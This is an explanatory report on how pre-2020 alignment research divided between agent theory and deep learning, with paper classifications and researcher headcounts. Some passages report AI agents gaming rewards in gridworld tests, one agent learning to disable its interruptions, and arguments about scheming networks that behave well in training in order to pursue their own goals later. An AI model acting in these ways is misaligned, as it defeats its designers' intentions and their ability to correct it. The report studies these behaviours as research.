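# How much alignment research before 2020 was about deep learning, and how much about agent theory

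## What is the claim that early alignment research was wasted?

Alignment research is technical work meant to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. A handful of people took it up in the early 2000s, and by the end of the 2010s it was a small research field. From about 2012, deep neural networks, which learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, overtook other approaches to building AI, and a decade later chatbots such as ChatGPT were built on them. Critics argue that alignment researchers prepared for a different kind of AI by spending the years before 2020 on the mathematics of perfectly rational agents, and that little of this work helps anyone align neural networks.

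The worry is much older than the field. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the subject, calls most thought on the alignment problem before 2000 extremely speculative, and notes that Alan Turing admitted he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on thinking machines. The first alignment researchers still had no advanced AI to experiment on, so they reasoned about what one might be like.

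### The terms

In a typical alignment problem, designers reward a cleaning robot for a tidy room but forget to mention the vase on the shelf. How can they stop the robot from breaking the vase without listing every object it must not break?

Agent theory, also called agent foundations, is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents. It covers decision theory (what a rational agent should choose), logical uncertainty (what odds to give a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved) and self-reference (how an agent can reason about itself or its copies). The idealised agent is usually an expected-utility maximiser. It has a utility function U, which gives every outcome o a number, and a probability for each outcome given each action a. It then picks the action with the highest value of

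EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes.

One question in agent theory is whether two computer programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without leaving themselves open to exploitation. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both gain if both cooperate instead of defecting. One answer comes from mathematical logic and involves no training data or neural networks. Suppose each program cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem resolves the apparent circularity. It says that if a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement P would make P true, then it can prove P. Let P be "both programs cooperate". Each program could use a proof of P to prove that the other will cooperate, so both would cooperate and P would be true. By the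 theorem, P therefore has a proof, and the programs cooperate.

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many layers and a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A training program runs examples through the network, measures the error, and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Nobody writes a utility function into the network. In the alignment field, deep-learning work is research that trains, tests or analyses such networks, or is designed specifically for them. One of its questions was whether people could teach a network a task just by judging its attempts, when they could not write down a formula for success. This work led to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward learned from people's judgements of its outputs.

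Paul Christiano, who wrote several agent-theory papers before he joined OpenAI, gave the name "prosaic alignment" to the problem of aligning advanced AI built with existing methods. *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history by former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, quotes Christiano's definition of such an AI as one "which doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". In his best-known question within this programme, Christiano assumes that a system which only imitates a human is safe, then asks whether designers could combine many such imitators into something more capable than any of them, and whether the combination would still be safe. He worked on much of this through arguments rather than trained networks, so prosaic alignment overlaps with deep-learning work but is not the same thing.

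### The organisations

Six organisations come up repeatedly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, was the main centre for agent theory. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, combined philosophy, forecasting and policy research with some technical work. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell started at the University of California, Berkeley in 2016, studied how machines can infer what people want, often in small simulated worlds that didn't require deep networks. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, had a safety team alongside the researchers who built its game-playing networks. OpenAI, which opened in San Francisco at the end of 2015, had a safety team led by Dario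 Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Google Brain, Google's other deep-learning group, employed a few safety researchers, including Amodei before he moved to OpenAI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), on which he was lead author, set out practical safety problems for machine-learning systems.

So half of these groups worked inside companies that were building deep networks. But a safety team at such a company could still write theory, so a researcher's employer is weak evidence of what they worked on.

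### What the critics say

Critics who call early alignment research "wasted" may mean that it assumed the wrong kind of AI, that it produced nothing usable, or that it left the field with mistaken beliefs. A critic can hold any one of these views and reject the others.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the complaint that early safety research studied the wrong kind of AI in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2023, days after the release of GPT-4. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said that much of the formative safety work "was done before people even believed in deep learning" and that it had not changed enough since, though he added that theory has a real role. Altman had a stake in the matter, since his company was selling the technology that safety researchers worried about, but people much friendlier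 to the early field agree with him on the facts. In *Guess I’m A Rationalist Now*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits the rationalists (the online community around Yudkowsky, where much early alignment thinking took place) with having seen the future sooner than others. He thinks their biggest errors about AI were to expect it too late and to overestimate how many new ideas it would need, when it mostly took more computing power and data.

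The second of those errors matters more here. If advanced AI needs several conceptual breakthroughs, a researcher in 2010 has good reason to study intelligence in the abstract, because the methods of the time will become obsolete. But if advanced AI needs only larger versions of a known method, it makes more sense to study that method. Some assumptions of agent theory do fit neural networks badly. Certain results assume an agent with unlimited computing power, or a sharp boundary between the agent's reasoning and the outside world, whereas a network runs on finite hardware and engineers can inspect and alter its internals.

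*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a related objection to modelling human values as preferences and rationality as the maximisation of expected utility. The paper argues that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values may not be comparable on one scale. This objection seems to apply as much to training a network on people's preferences as to proving theorems about ideal agents, so anyone who rejects the early field on these grounds also has to reject a good deal of deep-learning work.

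The complaint that nothing usable came out is a judgement about results. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023) reviewed the existing approaches to aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do) and said he was "really, really skeptical" of abstract work on decision theory by MIRI and similar independent researchers. An early contributor to the field, whose result lies behind the paper on cooperating programs and who had reason to defend the work, was also critical. In the comments on Ngo's *What just happened?*, this person calls agent foundations an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy but says it has little connection to the alignment of the AIs that companies are now developing. This is one person's view, and Ngo disagrees. He now favours agent foundations as a way to align neural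 networks.

Critics also cite MIRI's own pessimism as an admission of failure. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that on April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He called it obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Yudkowsky was predicting failure for everybody, including the people who worked on neural networks, and researchers can lose hope of solving a problem in time without thinking they studied the wrong part of it.

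Alex Turner makes the case about mistaken beliefs in most detail, and includes himself in the criticism. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) starts from a passage in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's influential 2014 book. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes, typically creates a system that seeks to maximise its reward signal. A clever enough system would then seize control of the signal itself, so Bostrom judged the method unpromising. Turner replies that in modern algorithms the reward roughly sets how strongly each training step changes the network. It strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, but it does not follow that the finished network seeks reward. Reinforcement learning has since become, in the form of RLHF, a standard tool for making language models behave as their developers intend.

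Turner's other main target is a counting argument about scheming. A scheming network behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goals later. The argument is that a well-behaved network needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have almost any goal and still earn high reward, so there are more possible schemers and training will probably produce one. Turner answers with a parallel case in which a network trains on 992 addition problems out of 100 million possible pairs of numbers. Nearly every function that fits those 992 answers gets most of the others wrong. By the same reasoning, the network should fail on new sums. But networks do learn to add numbers they have not seen, so counting the possibilities does not show which one training will find.

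Even if Turner is right on both points, neither is purely a criticism of agent theory. The counting argument is about trained networks, and the version he attacks comes from a Joe Carlsmith report published after 2020. Turner claims that early habits of thought survived into the deep-learning era and shaped what people worried about. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* similarly traces many extremely high estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe to a set of ideas under which hardly anyone could picture an advanced AI that was not a rational maximiser. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier extends the complaint to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. She faults them for not explaining why MIRI's worldview is still relevant nearly two decades on. Vaniver (2025), in a LessWrong post that links to her piece, was torn over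 whether that criticism was fair.

### The picture of a purely mathematical field

Critics and defenders of early alignment research disagree about its value but share a description of what it was. The clearest statement of that description comes from a defender, David Manheim, in *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI Safety*, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on July 6, 2023. He begins by saying that a decade earlier AI safety was "nearly synonymous with obscure mathematical investigations of hypothetical agentic systems". He says events have largely overtaken this, but argues that the mathematics is still worth doing.

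Manheim's sentence refers to a decade before July 2023, which is the summer of 2013. Neither OpenAI nor CHAI existed then, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was three years away. Ngo places a partial shift towards empirical work at around the time OpenAI opened and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, became active in the field. These descriptions can both be true, but Manheim's may not hold for the whole period before 2020, because the field was growing and a few later years could have produced more research than many earlier ones.

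### Why the share matters

The claim that early alignment research was "largely wasted" is about quantity. Suppose agent theory made up a share A of all technical alignment work, a fraction w of it was useless, and all the other work was of some use. The wasted share of the whole is then A × w. With invented figures of A = 80% and w = 90%, 72% of the work was wasted, and "largely wasted" is fair. With A = 30%, at most 30% was wasted, even if every theorem was worthless. To keep the word "largely", a critic would then have to show that much of the remaining work was useless too, and the mismatch between ideal agents and neural networks doesn't show that.

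The complaint about mistaken beliefs depends less on how much of the research was agent theory, because one widely read book can mislead a field even if most people in it never prove a theorem. The complaints about the wrong kind of AI and about missing results do depend on that share when they are applied to the whole field rather than just to agent theory.

Few critics give a number. Altman speaks of "a lot" of the formative work, and Aschenbrenner names a type of research without estimating how much of it there was. Turner estimates that early errors in foundational texts wasted tens of thousands of researcher-hours, including thousands of his own that went into theorems about power-seeking. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is between ten and fifty years of one person's work. Turner does not explain how he reached the figure or compare it with the field's total effort, so it could be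 most of what alignment researchers did before 2020 or a modest part of it. The split between agent theory and deep learning could also look quite different in people, in papers and in money, because a theorist needs little beyond a salary, while a deep-learning team also has to pay for engineers and computers.

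## How should a piece of work be assigned to one side or the other?

Counting people, papers or money requires a rule for sorting the work. Two categories, agent theory and deep learning, are not enough, because some work fits neither. Suppose a robot watches a person move around a small grid and infers from the route which squares the person values. The robot learns from data, so this research has little in common with a proof about programs that read each other's source code. But it involves no neural network either, and what the robot learns fits in a short list of numbers. Someone with only these two categories would rule out whichever one they checked first and put the work in the other.

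### Three bins and two shares

The remedy is a third bin, other machine-learning work, for alignment research that its authors frame in machine-learning terms but that doesn't depend on deep networks. Let T be the amount of agent theory, M the amount of other machine-learning work and D the amount of deep-learning work, in whatever unit one is counting. Then

narrow share = D / (T + M + D)

broad share = (M + D) / (T + M + D)

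This report leaves forecasting, governance and policy research out of all three amounts wherever a source makes that possible. Agent theory's share, the A in A × w, is one minus the broad share. That is the relevant figure for a critic who thinks the mistake was studying ideal agents. For a harsher critic, who thinks small grid worlds were no better a guide to neural networks than theorems were, the relevant figure is one minus the narrow share.

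There is no agreed classification of alignment papers, so the placements below are judgements. They are based on what the researchers studied and did, regardless of their employer or the paper's title.

### Where agent theory ends

MIRI's *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses a gap in probability theory. If A logically implies B, the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of B as of A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies this, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. Real reasoners have limited time and can't meet this standard.

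Their solution treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% means a price of 50 cents. The criterion is roughly that no trader with a limited appetite for risk and an efficiently computable strategy should be able to make unlimited profits at these prices. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets it and prove that any reasoner that does so will have sensible habits. For example, if there is no quick way to guess the digits of π, the algorithm eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that a far-off digit is a 7. They call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The paper is agent theory under any rule for assigning work, though a careless keyword search could classify it as machine learning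 because its abstract uses the word "learn" so often.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, is harder to place. It asks how to build an agent that neither seeks nor avoids being interrupted by a human. The answer depends on the learning algorithm, as Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, explain. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow from action a in situation s. After each step it updates the estimate:

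Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, α sets the size of the correction and γ discounts later rewards. The maximum is over every action a′ that the agent could take next. A closely related method, Sarsa, replaces that maximum with the value of the action the agent actually takes next. If a human keeps overriding the agent, the overrides affect Sarsa's estimates, and the agent learns to avoid places where they happen. Overrides don't have this effect in Q-learning, because its update uses only the value of the best available action. Orseau and Armstrong found that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, while Sarsa needs a modification.

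This result belongs with machine-learning work outside deep learning. It is a theoretical result about agents, which is a reason to call it agent theory, but it concerns two algorithms that programmers already used, and both can run on a plain table of numbers instead of a neural network.

The robot on the grid comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants by assuming that their behaviour is the best way to get it. The paper instead describes a game with two players, a human who knows the reward function and a robot that doesn't. Both receive the human's reward, so the human has a reason to teach the robot.

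In their worked example, the human makes two office supplies and the robot then makes many more. The robot can produce 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Her best immediate choice is to make two staples, but a robot that takes this at face value then makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 0.02 less at first, but the robot infers that she cares about both and makes 50 of each, worth 50. An expert demonstration, in which she makes the best immediate choice, is therefore not always the best way to teach the robot what she values.

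Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a known type of single-agent planning problem. They then tested their teaching method on a simulated grid with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, and it beat expert demonstration on every measure. The paper is a standard case for the middle bin because its proofs lean towards theory, its experiments lean towards machine learning, and neither needs a deep network.

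MIRI's own agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), shows why classifying work by employer is misleading. Jessica Taylor, who also worked on *Logical Induction*, wrote it with three colleagues. It lists eight open problems for systems that learn, such as how a learner can notice that its training examples fit more than one rule. Classifying it by employer would put it under agent theory, but its framing fits better with other machine-learning work. This is the least certain of the eight placements, because some of the problems, such as how to limit how hard a system pursues its goal, make just as much sense for an ideal agent.

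### Where deep learning begins

The boundary on the other side of the middle bin is at least as hard to draw. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five ways in which a learning system could cause accidents: it has harmful side effects, games its reward, gets too little human oversight, explores dangerously, or meets conditions unlike those it trained on. Most of its authors worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, and they cite the rise of deep reinforcement learning as a reason to study accidents. They contrast their practical approach with MIRI's, which they place at "a more philosophical level".

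The paper goes into the middle category, just short of deep-learning work, although all this makes it feel like deep learning. Amodei and colleagues propose experiments without running any, and most of their problems arise in any system that learns from rewards or labelled examples. Neural networks usually appear as examples. Many reasonable people would classify the paper differently.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* is the opposite case, since its subject looks old-fashioned but its experiments use deep networks. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a set of small worlds, each at most ten by ten squares and designed to isolate one safety problem. Every world has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score for how well the agent does what the designers wanted. The team trained two deep reinforcement-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. In several worlds, both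 agents earned high reward but scored badly on the hidden measure. In a boat race they moved back and forth instead of finishing, and in a garden they altered what they saw instead of watering the tomatoes.

One world has a button that disables interruptions. A2C learned to use it, while Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions after a small change to the code, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted. So a result from the middle bin applied to a neural network, at least in a toy setting.

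The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and the worlds don't require a network. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the worlds into text for language models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They write that the worlds came out of deep reinforcement learning research, but also that people traditionally use them "in tabular settings". Anyone classifying the worlds will choose the middle bin. But what Leike and colleagues did in 2017 was deep-learning work, since they trained deep networks and tested how safely the networks behaved.

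*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is easier to place. Its method, iterated amplification, is for tasks too hard for a person to do or judge. A person breaks a question into smaller ones, several copies of a model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer in one step. This makes the model slightly better, so the person and the new copies can together handle slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

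The team tried this with a version of the Transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, on five artificial puzzles, such as finding the distance between two of the 64 points in a network. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. A fixed algorithm stood in for the person, so, as Christiano and colleagues admit, the experiments couldn't show whether people can break up real problems this way. The work still counts as deep learning because the team trained deep networks. Without the experiments, the same proposal would have been much harder to classify.

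*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) presents that difficulty. Hubinger and colleagues ask what happens if training produces a network that itself searches for the best way to reach some goal. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its goal might differ from the training objective even if the two match on every training example. In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red. It may have learned to reach doors or red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors.

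*Risks from Learned Optimization* only narrowly counts as analysis of deep networks. It is about what gradual adjustment of weights produces, and neural networks are its main example throughout. The call is close because Hubinger and colleagues trained no models, MIRI supported the work, and Scott Garrabrant is also an author of *Logical Induction*. Their mesa-optimiser, which has an explicit objective and searches for high-scoring options, also looks much like the ideal agent of decision theory, and they say that one might appear in any sufficiently expressive learned system.

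### How far the rule moves the answer

These placements put one paper in agent theory, four in other machine-learning work and three in deep learning. The narrow share is 3/8, or 37.5%, and the broad share is 7/8, or 87.5%. Other people could reasonably sort the same papers differently. Someone strict might count a paper as deep learning only if its authors trained a network. Someone generous to deep learning might add the two research agendas, reasoning that deep networks were the obvious systems to apply them to. Someone generous to theory might count Orseau and Armstrong's paper, MIRI's agenda and the analysis of mesa-optimisers as agent theory.

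| Work | Main rule | Must train a network | Generous to deep learning | Generous to theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant and colleagues | Theory | Theory | Theory | Theory |
| Orseau and Armstrong | Other ML | Other ML | Other ML | Theory |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Other ML | Other ML | Other ML | Other ML |
| MIRI's 2016 agenda | Other ML | Other ML | Deep | Theory |
| Amodei and colleagues | Other ML | Other ML | Deep | Other ML |
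| Leike and colleagues | Deep | Deep | Deep | Deep |
| Christiano and colleagues | Deep | Deep | Deep | Deep |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Deep | Other ML | Deep | Theory |
| **Narrow share** | 37.5% | 25% | 62.5% | 25% |
| **Broad share** | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 50% |

The narrow share more than doubles between the strictest rule and the most generous one, even though the set of papers is the same. The broad share falls only when papers that theorists could claim are counted as agent theory. It would fall further, to 37.5%, if agent theory also included the paper on the cooperative game between human and robot, whose theorems some readers will find more important than its experiments.

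These percentages are not estimates for the whole field, because eight papers are far too few and most are on the list because people could disagree about how to classify them. The percentages don't show a trend either, even though all three deep-learning papers date from 2017 or later and the other five from 2016. Each paper also counts once, regardless of how many people worked on it or for how long.

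### Whether motive matters

All eight papers clearly bear on the safety of advanced AI. The connection is less clear for many papers on neural networks. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing. Adversarial-robustness researchers study how a tiny change to an image can make a network misclassify it, and how to prevent this. Both kinds of work could help with alignment, but a researcher might do either one only to make a product more reliable.

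Riedel and Deibel compiled the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, the main catalogue of papers from this period. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Riedel and Deibel include a paper if concern about the safety of such AI directly motivated it and it has something substantive to contribute. The paper doesn't have to mention transformative AI, since some authors work in places where that would look odd. They exclude work that somebody would probably have written without this concern, and their standard example is the literature on adversarial examples.

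The rule lowers the deep-learning share because the robustness papers it excludes would have added equally to the numerator and denominator, which raises any share below 100%. Suppose eight outside papers on robustness joined the eight papers above. Under the main rule, the narrow share would rise from 3/8 to 11/16, or 69%, and the broad share from 7/8 to 15/16, or 94%.

In principle the rule should also exclude some theory, since philosophers argued about decision theory for decades without worrying about AI. But Riedel and Deibel say they generally include articles on the foundations of decision theory for artificial general intelligence, so most of the work they exclude is on deep learning.

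The rule is also hard to apply evenly. In the comments under the announcement, a researcher who had worked on neural-network verification (proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's answer) noted that the database included a robustness paper with DeepMind co-authors but not a more widely cited one by the same lead author from the same year. He suspected that the compilers were judging motive by the name of the organisation. Riedel agreed that this could happen and said that he would drop most of the DeepMind robustness papers too. While those papers remain in the database, they raise the deep-learning share, which the rule otherwise lowers.

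The same commenter's deeper objection was, in effect, that the test penalises safety work for succeeding. He thought that if a small group at MIRI had worked on verification and the rest of the field had ignored it, the group's papers would have qualified. Instead, a few early papers made verification popular among academics, so it looked like something people would have done anyway. Riedel answered that the hypothetical MIRI papers shouldn't qualify either, and that he and Deibel lacked the expertise to pick out the influential early papers by hand.

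How much this matters depends on what the share is for. Someone who wants to know how much useful knowledge about neural networks existed by 2020 should count the robustness papers, whatever the motive for writing them. But the complaint about wasted research is that alignment researchers used their own time badly, and work by people who weren't trying to solve alignment is not evidence against that. The motive test is therefore the right one for judging the complaint, even if nobody can apply the test very precisely.

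## How many researchers worked on deep learning, and how many on agent theory?

Nobody at the time published a headcount that separated deep-learning researchers from agent theorists. People counted the staff at each organisation, usually to show how few there were. Splitting those counts requires guessing what each organisation's staff worked on, and the field was so small that one or two wrong guesses change the result.

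### The end of 2016

Sebastian Farquhar, a researcher at FHI, gave headcounts for the end of 2016 in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an AI Impacts post mainly about spending. MIRI had the largest technical group, with 7 research fellows. DeepMind probably came next, with the equivalent of 3 to 4 people working full time (FTEs). He wrote that OpenAI and Google Brain "probably have 0.5-1.5 FTEs", which could mean each of them or the two together.

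| Reading of the OpenAI and Google Brain figure | Industry | Industry plus MIRI | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.5 together | 3.5–5.5 | 10.5–12.5 | 33–44% |
| 0.5–1.5 each | 4–7 | 11–14 | 36–50% |

On either reading, between a third and a half of this group worked for companies that were building deep networks. The field was therefore not made up only of pure mathematicians, but the figures are uncertain. Farquhar based the DeepMind number on anecdotes about hiring, and Google did not confirm it. Most of DeepMind's safety researchers had also only just joined. Because the count is taken on the last day of the year, someone who started in December counts as a whole researcher after a month's work. Industry's share of the research done during 2016 was therefore lower than the table suggests.

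The sum also leaves out many people. FHI had a few technical researchers, CHAI was starting up, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, had begun funding small academic projects. Farquhar found more than 50 organisations with an explicit AI-safety programme in 2016 but gave headcounts for only these four. He described the academic work as very diverse, so it probably included all three kinds of research, but nobody recorded the proportions.

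### Why employer is only a proxy

Classifying industry staff as deep-learning researchers and MIRI's staff as agent theorists is convenient but sometimes wrong for both groups. Laurent Orseau worked on the theory of interruptible agents at DeepMind, and MIRI had a machine-learning agenda in 2016.

The broad share depends heavily on how much of MIRI's effort went into that agenda. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 post that tried to estimate the size of the field, put the agenda at "about half" of MIRI's research since 2016. If that was true at the end of 2016, and 3.5 of the 7 research fellows are counted under other machine-learning work, the broad share for the four organisations is between 67% and 75%. The narrow share stays at a third to a half.

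But *2017 in review* (2018) reports that MIRI focused less on this agenda that year, because the problems had turned out to be less obviously tractable than those in MIRI's other work. The researchers on it left for other projects, which was the main reason MIRI's spending differed from its plan. So "about half" may be fair for 2016 but can't be right for later years, at least for this agenda.

### Counting again in 2018

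In 2018 Sören Mindermann, a researcher who has worked at FHI and CHAI, counted 37 safety-focused researchers outside MIRI and another 38 people who worked on safety part-time. He left the number of MIRI staff blank, and Daniel Filan, a researcher at CHAI, put it at 8 to 11.

MIRI's later announcements suggest that it had 13 or 14 research staff in the second half of 2018. At the end of 2019, MIRI (2019) wrote that it had added eight research staff in two years and that a ninth, due in February, would bring the team to 20. That implies 11 at the end of 2017. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) names three people who joined the research staff in 2018, which makes 14 by December. As of that September, MIRI (2018) had announced only two new hires, which would make 13. These counts assume that nobody left without being mentioned in the posts.

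If MIRI had 14 full-time researchers, the 37 elsewhere made up 73% of the total (37 of 51). If it had 13, they made up 74%. Assuming everyone at MIRI did agent theory, these figures are upper limits on the share who did machine learning of any kind, because they count everyone outside MIRI as doing it. Some of those 37 surely didn't. FHI in particular employed people who did theory, and each theorist among the 37 lowers the share by about two percentage points.

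Agent theorists could have been the majority in 2018 only if at least 12 of Mindermann's 37 researchers worked on agent theory, along with all 14 people at MIRI. That seems unlikely. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), who then ran MIRI, named only three other dedicated technical alignment teams: CHAI and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. None of the three specialised in agent theory.

The narrow share is harder to estimate because CHAI did much of its work in small simulated worlds. If Mindermann's 37 include CHAI's 8 to 11 researchers, and none of those trained deep networks, then at most 26 to 29 of the 51 people (51% to 57%) did deep-learning work. Some CHAI researchers did use deep networks, so the maximum could be a little higher. But excluding the theorists and the people in the middle category at OpenAI, DeepMind and FHI would lower the estimate, probably by more than including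 those CHAI researchers would raise it.

The 38 part-timers could change both figures. If each gave half their time to safety and none worked at MIRI, they would add 19 FTE and raise the upper limit on the broad share from 73% to 80%. Besides its permanent staff, MIRI hosted nine research interns in 2018 for an average of two and a half months each, or about 1.9 FTE. It also had unpaid or part-time associates, including Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Vanessa Kosoy, who worked on the mathematical theory of learning.

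### MIRI's engineers and its undisclosed research

This section treats MIRI's staff as theorists, but from late 2017 MIRI mostly hired programmers. MIRI (2017) announced its first two engineers that December, Jesse Liptrap, who had worked on Google's Knowledge Graph, and Nick Tarleton, who had been lead architect at a search startup. It planned to hire about ten more research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and especially wanted people with machine-learning experience. Buck Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun, the two recruits of September 2018, had both been software engineers, and Edward Kmett, who joined later that year, was a well-known developer in the programming language Haskell.

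MIRI's disclosures about its work suggest that it had not switched to deep learning, although its job advertisements alone might give that impression. Soares described a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", designed from the start to be transparent, as an alternative to gradient descent. Gradient descent trains a neural network by adjusting its weights step by step, so the programme aimed to replace the basis of deep learning. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell and often thought about it in terms of type theory, a branch of logic that programmers use to rule out certain errors before a program runs. Soares said that engineers who wanted clear feedback could ask questions such as whether the code type-checked or whether there was a proof. He also warned that the new methods would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon.

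Soares called this work quite contiguous with MIRI's earlier research. He thought anyone who was not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new programme either. That is a good reason to count the engineers under agent theory. But they built and tested software, which a strict definition of agent theory as mathematics and philosophy doesn't cover, and a method for optimisation is arguably an unusual kind of machine learning. If half of MIRI's 14 researchers in 2018 belong under other machine-learning work, the upper limit on the broad share rises from 73% to 86%. The narrow share stays the same, because none of the work MIRI described was deep learning.

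Nobody outside MIRI could check the description, because MIRI had been withholding more of its results since early 2017 and made non-disclosure the default for its research in 2018. Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent-foundations work, had predicted how much progress MIRI would publish in each area in 2018. According to MIRI, a larger share of the research stayed private than he had expected. A count of researchers therefore includes people on the private programme who may be missing from a count of papers.

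MIRI's staff grew from 11 to 19 between the end of 2017 and the end of 2019, but they were split between agent foundations and the new programme, and MIRI didn't publish a breakdown. The number working on agent foundations may hardly have grown.

### People who changed sides

Researchers also moved between the camps, so adding up headcounts from different years can count the same person twice. In early 2017, Farquhar reported that several key researchers had left MIRI, FHI and FLI for DeepMind and OpenAI.

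AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field that Issa Rice developed, lists some people who may have moved between the two camps. Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna appear under both MIRI and DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, Ryan Carey, Benjamin Mann and Jeremy Schlatter appear under both MIRI and OpenAI. This shows that the camps had people in common, but the list gives no dates for these positions, so it doesn't show who moved where. It also mixes staff with advisers and associates. For example, Stuart Russell appears under MIRI and Nick Bostrom under DeepMind, though neither was an employee there.

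AI Watch lists 9,061 positions, but it doesn't show how researchers were split between deep learning and agent theory, because the subject field is "unknown" for 8,928 of them (98.5%). Only 49 positions are labeled "technical research". About two-thirds of the positions also lack an end date, so the data can't show who was active in a given year.

Some researchers moved from industry to MIRI. At the end of 2019, MIRI introduced recent recruits including Schlatter, who had contributed to OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2, and Evan Hubinger, a former OpenAI intern and the lead author of the paper on mesa-optimisers. Hubinger's planned work at MIRI was on deep learning. He intended to study inner alignment, the problem that paper describes, for Christiano's amplification method.

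Others changed their approach without changing employer. Around December 2018, Abram Demski, one of MIRI's main decision theorists, gave up what he called the "classical decision-theory" mindset. He had treated learning and decision-making as separate problems and now wanted a theory of agents that learn. Kosoy already worked this way. In 2019, at a workshop of ICLR, one of the main deep-learning conferences, she presented a paper on how a reinforcement learner can avoid irreversible mistakes with a little help from an adviser. This work was still theory, and neither of them trained networks for it, but it was closer to machine learning than proofs about programs that read each other's source code.

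### The rougher totals

People often cite two other figures for these years. The figure of about 30 researchers in 2017 comes from a 2022 Twitter thread by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who later said he had written it off the top of his head. Vox reported in 2020 that about 50 people in the world worked full-time on technical AI safety. Neither figure is broken down by type of research.

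These figures are useful mainly as a check on the total number of researchers. A total of 30 in 2017 fits reasonably well between the 11 to 14 people at Farquhar's four organisations and the 50 or so in 2018. The Vox figure fits less well, because it would mean that the field did not grow during two years in which MIRI alone added several researchers. Vox probably used an old number or a narrower definition than Mindermann's.

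Broader counts give higher totals. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* lists 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for technical alignment research, since its launch in 2018. To the writer's knowledge, 37 of them worked on the subject full-time. (The match with Mindermann's number is a coincidence, because the forum's contributors included MIRI staff.) An annual review of the field's research in 2019 covered about 110 researchers who had published that year. Counts like these mix full-time staff with students and hobbyists. The forum count probably also overrepresents theory, because MIRI published much of its agent-foundations research there, while deep-learning teams could publish at machine-learning conferences.

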